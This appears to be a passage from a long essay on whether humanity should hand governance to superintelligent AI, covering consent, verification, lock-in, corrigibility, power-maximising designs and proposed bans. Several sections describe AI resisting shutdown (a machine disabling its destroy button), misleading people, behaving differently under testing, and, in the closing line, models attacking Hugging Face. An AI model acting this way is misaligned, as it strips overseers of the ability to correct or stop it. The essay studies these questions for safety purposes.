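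Teslo objects to the lack of consent. She could not see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, or when most of humanity would have agreed to be governed by one. An employee of a leading AI company told her that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative and feared extinction more. Very few people work at such companies, and the roughly eight billion others have not had a chance to respond.

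She also asks how people would stay useful to one another once machines did all the work. This loss is separate from losing control, since people could govern themselves and still have nothing useful to do. Some German evidence suggests that how people feel about it may depend partly on whether they are expected to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, in *Changing Identity* (2014), found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though they were already out of work. If nobody had a job, nobody would feel ashamed of not having one. But pensioners often help their families and neighbours, and Teslo worries that a machine would do that better too.

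In a New York Times essay, published in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, Ezra Klein imagined that Americans had a red button that would make China the world's supreme power, so far ahead that Americans could hardly understand what it was doing. In return, they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they could never take back control. Klein then asked readers to imagine the same bargain with AI in place of China.

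Many Americans would refuse to press the button, but they might refuse because they don't trust China to keep the bargain. Klein stipulates that the rewards arrive, though readers may find this hard to believe. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and relies partly on stronger countries for its defence, and few Costa Ricans seem to think their lives are worse for it. But they still elect their own government. Pettit cares most about that, and the strongest forms of handover would remove it.

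Klein also connects control with understanding. OpenAI's mathematical systems had recently solved two problems in his father's field that had seemed completely out of reach. Klein admits he never understood his father's mathematics, so in one sense nothing would change for him if only machines understood it. But a layman can now ask several mathematicians and compare their answers, which he could do only with machines if no human understood the subject.

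### What Anthropic's staff and its chief executive say

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. They described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems safely rather than fight to keep it. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are statistically safer than human drivers. Mills also reported an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

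Amodei answered the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since ancient times. He doubts they were right, but argues that even if they were, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills's follow-up report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he had mixed views on automating those tasks because it would save many lives but could also eliminate jobs.

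The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* notes that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had told The New York Times that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, and in 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans. Both remarks concern tasks, so they are compatible with his denial. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps by standards derived from human values. This is harder to reconcile with his denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered it as only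 one possibility.

The reported views and the denial could both be accurate, since employees can disagree with their chief executive. Anonymous sources can't show how many do. Both sides also had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their initial price that day. Amodei accused rivals who praise human agency of "vibes-based" positioning and said they weren't building anything different. Those rivals include Alexandr Wang of Meta, who had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that offering to cure cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be a terrible sales pitch.

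The distinction between tasks and governing is sensible but hard to apply. Designing a cancer drug is a task. Deciding whether a public health service should buy that drug or hire more nurses is governing, and a machine that designs all the drugs will probably have the best information about that choice. If ministers always followed its advice, they would remain in office but the machine would be making the decisions. Amodei accepts that there are many hard cases. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he wants them divided among governments, companies, society and individuals, with no single decision-maker.

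His argument from legitimacy also leaves more room for handover than it first appears to. Democracies already let unelected officials, such as judges and central bankers, make some decisions. Most people regard this as legitimate because elected bodies set the terms and can change them. By the same standard, a machine could legitimately set interest rates, and perhaps do much more, as long as voters could take the power back.

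### How anyone could verify benevolence

Alexander's godlike AI takes charge only after people are satisfied that it is aligned, and Teslo asks how they ever could be. Testing can rule out frequent failures. If a system passes *n* independent tests in a row, people can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests that limit is 3 in 10,000, so if a machine made a million decisions a day, as many as 300 of them might still be bad.

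More tests would lower the limit, but they wouldn't show how the machine will behave once it holds power that nobody can take back, which is what people most need to know. People can't stage that situation convincingly without giving the machine that power, and models sometimes behave differently in situations that look like tests.

Checking is also difficult when the machine knows more than its examiners. Klein describes physicists who gave AI systems 50 hard problems from unpublished work. They first scored the best system too low. It correctly insisted that the mistakes were theirs, and it had solved 98% of the problems. The physicists could settle the disagreement by redoing the calculations, but citizens would have no such check if a machine ruler told them they were mistaken about what was good for them.

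*AI 2040* deals with this by having people verify machines of roughly human ability, which then check their successors. If each check has a 99% chance of preserving good goals, the chance that the goals survive 20 generations is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Better checks would raise that figure. Researchers might also learn to read a machine's goals directly from its internal workings, which would help more than any number of tests, but nobody can do this reliably yet.

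People have never been able to verify the benevolence of human rulers either. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people should ask how to organize institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule. Elections work fairly well even though voters often misjudge candidates, because voters can correct their mistakes later. People couldn't correct a mistake after the strongest form of handover, so it would require far more certainty about the machine than voters have had about any president.

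### Whether one generation can agree for the next

Suppose every adult in the world voted on a permanent handover in 2040 and 80% agreed. By 2090, only people aged 68 or over would have voted. Everyone younger would live under a ruler they had never accepted and could not remove.

Thomas Jefferson raised the problem of binding future generations in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and that no society can make a perpetual constitution. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in just under 19 years, and concluded that every law should lapse after 19. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. A permanent handover to machines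 would take that freedom even from people who had never agreed to give it up.

Supporters of a handover can reply that refusing one also binds later generations. Someone who dies in 2060 of a disease that a machine government would have cured in 2045 never agreed to the refusal. They are right that either choice is made for people not yet born, but a refusal is easier for those people to reverse. If people refused a handover in 2040, their grandchildren could still accept one in 2090, provided the technology was still available, whereas they could not undo a permanent handover.

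### Whether people could take power back

Making the handover revocable would answer much of this objection, and would make the machine more like the friend with the key. The machine would have to step down when ordered to, and people could not enforce that order without the help of something else strong enough to do so. Alexander's loyal soldiers might be strong enough, so a machine president would be safer in a country that already had them, as long as the soldiers and the president did not share a flaw.

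People would also have to be able to govern after taking power back. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Approving a machine's proposals is less demanding than writing them, just as watching an autopilot is less demanding than flying. A country that wanted to keep the option of taking power back might need to let human officials run some cities or ministries without the machine, even though they would do it worse. Voters would probably object to having worse hospitals so that officials could stay in practice.

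Another difficulty is that a machine that could win any argument would win every vote on whether to keep it, even when it deserved to lose. People could forbid it to campaign, but it could still shape their opinions while running the schools and answering most of their questions.

Making a handover easy to revoke would also defeat one of its purposes. Alexander worries that defenders of freedom have to win every time because a dictator has to win only once. If a dictator had a 1% chance of seizing an AI-equipped state each year, the state would have about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of staying free for 200 years. A machine guardian that nobody could remove might prevent this. But if a bare majority could dismiss the guardian overnight, a demagogue could have it dismissed and then take over. Countries face the same problem with constitutions, and usually solve it by making them hard, but not impossible,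 to change. If ending a handover took two large majorities ten years apart, a demagogue would find it much harder to remove the guardian, and the next generation could still do so.

### Whether opponents have a stable alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, dislikes the idea of handing control to AI but thinks most of its opponents have nothing to put in its place. He argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen either leads to something worse or would soon collapse. He also thinks that most AI companies know people don't want to hand over control, and that they talk vaguely about democracy and hope wiser AI systems will help them find an answer later.

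This is a fair criticism of much of what the companies' leaders said that autumn. Altman wants people to keep agency over the future but does not explain how they would do so while competitors delegated more to machines. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is more specific. He would use trusted AI systems to monitor the others, so that people could stay in control and any misaligned systems would remain too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would work only if somebody limited how fast AI improves, and that Barak has no good way to do that. Barak's plan would also still hand some control to machines, though less, because people would have to trust the AI systems doing the monitoring.

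Mowshowitz's argument that the alternatives to handover are dangerous does not show that handover would be good. If nobody can verify that the machine is benevolent, handing it power may be no more stable than the alternatives, and people would have less chance to recover from a failure.

He may also be asking for more stability than people have ever had. No democracy has lasted without effort. Athens lost its democracy in 411 BC and again in 404 BC, and restored it both times. The Athenians could do that because the oligarchs who had overthrown it were about as clever and as well armed as they were. People would not be so evenly matched with a superintelligence, so an arrangement that they had to keep repairing would work only while the machines were too weak to stop them from repairing it.

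## How far human choices made beforehand would still count

If people could not repair their arrangements with superintelligent machines later, much would depend on how they first set those arrangements up. When Bostrom compared people with gorillas, he noted that people have an advantage gorillas never had, because "we get to build the stuff", so in principle they could build a machine that protects human values. He thought this would be very difficult and that they would probably get only one chance, since a machine with other values would stop them from replacing it.

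### What moving first is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 if the machine has humane values and 0.1 if it doesn't. If people rush, the machine has a 0.3 chance of having humane values, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If they prepare better, the machine has a 0.6 chance of having humane values, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Their choice to prepare rather than rush therefore raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.24, even if nothing they do after switching the machine on has any effect.

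A machine that keeps learning might not keep its values. If humane values last only half the time, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.1 when they don't last, better preparation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 0.22 to 0.34. That increase of 0.12 is a measure of people's influence, and it is half what it would be if humane values always lasted.

Values that last are useful only if they are the right ones. Suppose instead that humane values always last, and that people manage to notice and replace bad ones half the time:

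| | Values always last | Humane values last half the time | People replace bad values half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome if people rush | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Chance if they prepare better | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Influence of preparing | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

People who rush but can replace a bad machine have a slightly better chance (0.62) than people who prepare well but can't replace one (0.58). Preparing still helps people who can replace a bad machine, but less than it helps those who can't, because replacement gives them another way to fix a mistake.

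The example treats people as one party making one choice, but a few companies train the leading models, so most of this influence belongs to them and to any government that can give them orders.

Besides shaping a machine's values, people can prepare defences. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the danger from a technology depends partly on what people develop before it. A country that has a working missile shield before its rivals have missiles is much safer than one that starts building the shield afterwards. Similarly, people could improve their chances by securing computers and preparing for engineered diseases before anyone builds a superintelligence.

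### Whether choosing the chooser is control

Under the original American constitution, each presidential elector voted for two people, and the runner-up became vice-president. In 1800 Thomas Jefferson tied with his own running mate, and by 1804 the states had amended the rule. Several of the constitution's authors were still alive and could help correct their mistake. James Madison, the last of them, died in 1836. What they wrote still influences American government, but they can no longer correct it.

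People can also lose control over a ruler within their own lifetimes. Cardinals elect a pope but cannot dismiss him, even if they regret their choice. They choose again only when he dies or resigns. A superintelligence might do neither, so its makers might never get a second choice.

Choosing such a machine would give people influence but not control, which Chin and colleagues say includes being able to reset goals. The makers could set a goal and perhaps achieve it, but they could not change it afterwards unless the machine's goals included letting people change their minds.

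Jefferson's objection to binding later generations would also apply to such a machine. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective (2026), quotes Thomas Paine's similar attack on "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave". Paine's objection applies even to people who try to preserve good values. Most political thinkers of his time saw no reason for women to vote, and if they could have made their values permanent, women might never have gained that right.

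### How machines could preserve goals

The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that choices made now could matter for more than a few centuries. Many people doubt this because the effects of most past choices have faded. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. Past rulers, he argues, lost their influence over the future because they died, could not decide what the next generation would value, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI might remove all these limits.

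Lock-in is a state of the world that lasts a very long time and is hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

MacAskill describes how a dominant government could do this by training an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, giving it authority over the machines that serve as soldiers and police, and storing copies of the AGI in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

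Digital storage makes part of this easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AGI takes up a trillion bits and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A program compares nine separate copies every year and repairs them by majority vote. It gets a bit wrong only if at least five of the nine copies of that bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵, or 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. Over a billion years, the chance that even one of the trillion bits changes permanently is about one in eight million.

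Majority voting protects the data but doesn't guarantee that the machine will apply its goals as its makers intended. Madison's ghost would have to decide whether reading someone's email counts as searching his papers. The original might decide such cases badly if it never learned about new inventions, but its goals might drift if it kept learning. All the copies would share any flaw in the original's reasoning, so they could all fall for the same misleading argument. A rival power could also overthrow the arrangement, unless one government dominated the world or defence had become much easier than attack.

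Nobody can yet give a machine an exact set of goals, so no government could lock in the values of its choice today. But a superintelligence that ended up with strange goals by accident could still use the same copies and checks to keep them.

Rulers who want to stay in power forever don't need to know how at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold on for ten years, and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before and the rulers have a 90% chance of surviving each. Ten periods last 10,230 years, and the rulers' chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That chance keeps falling with each further period. If the rulers also halve their risk each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. Permanent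 rule therefore requires the risk to keep shrinking. Better surveillance and forecasting might achieve that, though no past government has.

MacAskill guesses that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, over how good the long-run future will be. He thinks most of that third will come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as who governs after AGI and how people divide up other star systems. He also suggests that the American founders may have shaped the very long run, if the United States leads in superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas. But the founders' ideas have lasted so far because each generation has chosen to keep and revise them, and lock-in would remove that choice.

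### Whether ours is the most influential time

The philosopher Derek Parfit believed present generations have unusual influence. "We live during the hinge of history", he wrote in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought the coming centuries would be the most dangerous humanity would ever face, and that people would survive them if they acted wisely.

MacAskill (2022), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that we are probably not living at the most influential time. He measured a time's influence by how much expected good someone could do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it for later. If an enormous number of people will ever live, the prior probability that we are among the most influential of them is very low, and he thought the evidence was too weak to overcome this. He also argued that people's ability to influence events has been growing and will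 probably keep growing, which would make later generations more influential than ours.

Suppose that a quadrillion people will ever live and that a million of them count as the most influential. A person picked at random has a one-in-a-billion chance of being among them. But we know that we were born early. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential million are all among the first 200 billion people, the chance for each of those people is at least one in two million, or 500 times higher. That is still small, so we would need strong additional evidence to conclude that we are among the most influential, but the evidence could be much weaker than MacAskill's argument suggests.

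His argument from growing influence assumes the trend will continue, but superintelligence might end it. The number of American horses also grew for generations before it collapsed.

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2023) criticized both arguments and found important ambiguities in MacAskill's definition. Measuring influence per unit of resources can give odd results. July 1914, for example, was an extremely important time but not a good time to spend money. A few cabinets decided whether Europe would go to war, and a citizen with £1,000 to spend could have done almost nothing about it.

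MacAskill's 2025 essay doesn't contradict his earlier paper, since a century can be very important without being the most important. The ranking matters mostly to philanthropists deciding whether to spend money now or save it for a more influential generation. If machines could lock in values this century, saving is risky because there may be no later chance to influence those values. For most other decisions the ranking hardly matters, just as people can have good reason to vote in an election that isn't the most important in history.

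### Machines that accept correction

People would have less need to get everything right at the start if the machine let them correct it. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it allows people to change its goals or shut it down. Russell proposed a machine that leaves its off switch alone because it is uncertain what people want. As it becomes more certain, it has less reason to leave the switch alone. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a machine that would accept shutdown even without that uncertainty.

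One idea was to make the machine indifferent to being shut down. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing its work and nothing if someone shuts it down first. It then has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers also give it 10 points for shutting down when told to, it no longer has a reason to resist. The two rewards have to be equal, because a machine that got 12 points for shutting down would try to provoke people into pressing the switch.

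A machine that is indifferent to the switch also has no reason to maintain it. If testing the switch lowers its score by a tenth of a point, the machine will let the switch break, and if it designs a successor, it may leave the switch out. The main difficulty is to build a machine that prefers that people be able to correct it but has no preference about which corrections they make. If it preferred some corrections to others, it could influence which ones people asked for.

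Even a machine that obeyed every correction would help only if people made good ones. Over a long relationship, as in Oberman's model, people may keep the right to overrule a machine but lose the ability to do without its advice. Corrigibility also doesn't determine whose corrections a machine accepts, so a corrigible machine could help a president stay in power or help voters remove him.

### Machines that aim to increase human power

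A machine could instead protect people's choices because that is its goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a machine that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they might want. The machine doesn't try to find out what anyone wants, since people change their minds and a machine can easily misread them.

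For each goal a person might have, the machine estimates *C*, the probability that she would achieve it, with a discount for delay. It squares these numbers, adds them up, and measures her power in bits:

power = log₂(sum of all *C*²)

Someone who can achieve any one of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, has a ½ probability of achieving whichever goal she has, so her power is log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Squaring the probability makes unreliable options count for less, which gives the machine a reason to make people's choices work dependably.

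It then has to combine the power of different people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a formula from a list of axioms:

total power = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−*ξ* × power))

*ξ* sets how strongly the machine favours the least powerful. If *ξ* is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, the machine can't increase the total by taking one person's last bit, however much power it gives the other. But if three people have 1 bit each, it can increase the total by taking one person's last bit, as long as it raises the other two above 2 bits each. To protect one person's last bit against gains for everyone else on Earth, *ξ* would have to be about 33, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Whoever chose *ξ* would decide how much one person may lose for the benefit of others.

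The idea worked in a very small test. Heitzig and Potham simulated a robot and a person in a grid, with a locked door in the person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without being told where the person wanted to go. Their mathematical analysis also suggests that such a machine would ask for confirmation. If a person is fairly patient and gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the machine does best to have her confirm the order once before it acts, which by their formula raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96.

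The main difficulty is that the machine might stop people from switching it off, and would be more likely to do so the more useful it became. If it greatly increased people's power, destroying it would permanently reduce that power. In the 2026 analysis, the machine disables its destroy button under most assumptions. It usually keeps its pause button, but not if it expects people to use either button too often or if people would lose too much power while it was paused.

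Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since the machine would refuse only when refusing increased human power by its own measure. But people might want to replace it because they thought the measure was wrong, and it would judge their request by that same measure. Its makers would then be unable to count on removing it, much as the cardinals can't remove a pope they have elected. The machine might also mislead people about how others will behave, if knowing the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals. And it might gain more power than people do by making discoveries that only it understands.

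Some of these problems may have solutions. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume that it has a small chance of becoming random or even hostile, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it. They also don't want it to maximize its measure of power as hard as it can, because the measure will almost certainly miss something important. They ask for independent experts to look for ways the approach could fail. So far they have analysed simple situations and run a grid-world simulation, which is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

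### Whether superintelligence has to arrive

People can also choose whether to build a superintelligence at all. When physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, some worried it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hoel, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped the test if the chance had been higher than three in a million. The 10% that the median researcher gave in the AI Impacts survey is more than 30,000 times higher, though it includes outcomes in which people survive. The 10% is also less reliable, because nobody can do a calculation for superintelligence comparable to the one Compton's colleagues could do for the spread of a fire in the atmosphere, but that uncertainty is hardly a reason to be less careful.

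In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included political opponents such as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

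Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, explained in Persuasion in June 2026 how countries could enforce an international ban on superintelligence. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs to make them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as small cities, and inspectors can see them in satellite images. Countries in the agreement would ban superintelligence at home and use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside it.

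Miotti thinks this will work only for a limited time, because better algorithms and chips will reduce the resources a project needs. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds every year. After five years it would take about 400 chips, which would fit in a small building. A prohibition would then need much more intrusive inspections, or limits on research as well as on chips.

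Miotti compares his proposal to the control of nuclear weapons and notes that nobody has used one in war since 1945. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and four of them acquired theirs without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. The world has survived this spread because governments could deter one another from using the weapons. If Miotti is right that a superintelligence would act on its own goals, a single violation might cause a catastrophe. AI projects are easier to detect than some other banned programmes, though. After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme to make them in laboratories that could pass for medical research.

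*AI 2040* proposes a temporary halt, and in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In the invented example at the start of this section, a delay that raised the chance of humane values from 0.3 to 0.6 would be worth 24 percentage points. If people did not use the delay to prepare, it would achieve nothing, and people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured.

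### Who benefits from calling it inevitable

Some people who build AI say that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone decides. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that this claim serves their interests. He thinks that technology leaders who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them. Investors and researchers who believe the prediction bring the companies money and talent, which helps make it come true. Governments hold back from regulating because they fear falling behind.

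He also thinks that talk of extinction lets the companies pose as humanity's guardians and distracts from harms that AI causes now, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. His main example of where power lies is what happened after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Microsoft, the company's largest funder, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and he was soon back in charge.

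O'Sullivan is right that inevitability is a poor argument. Hoel similarly compares AI progress to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which held because companies put vast amounts of money and effort into keeping it true. A trend that depends on spending can slow if the spending stops. Governments can also intervene. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable both.

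O'Sullivan's suspicion of warnings about extinction is less convincing. Executives may profit from such warnings, but that doesn't make the warnings false, and Miotti's group wants to prohibit what the executives are trying to build. O'Sullivan also notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century. That record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence about systems that already do work their predecessors could not.

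Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. Nielsen notes that a strong enough argument that AI threatens human survival would probably lead people to act to avert the threat. Someone who forecasts that people will lose control whatever they do has to assume that people will hear the forecast and still not stop.

By the autumn of 2026, no country had prohibited the development of superintelligence, and no treaty against it was in force. Miotti counted more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who wanted binding limits, but he found little support in Washington for international cooperation, and President Trump had rejected new rules. Hoel called on American voters and their representatives to take control from the companies immediately. OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face, but the company itself decided when to resume.
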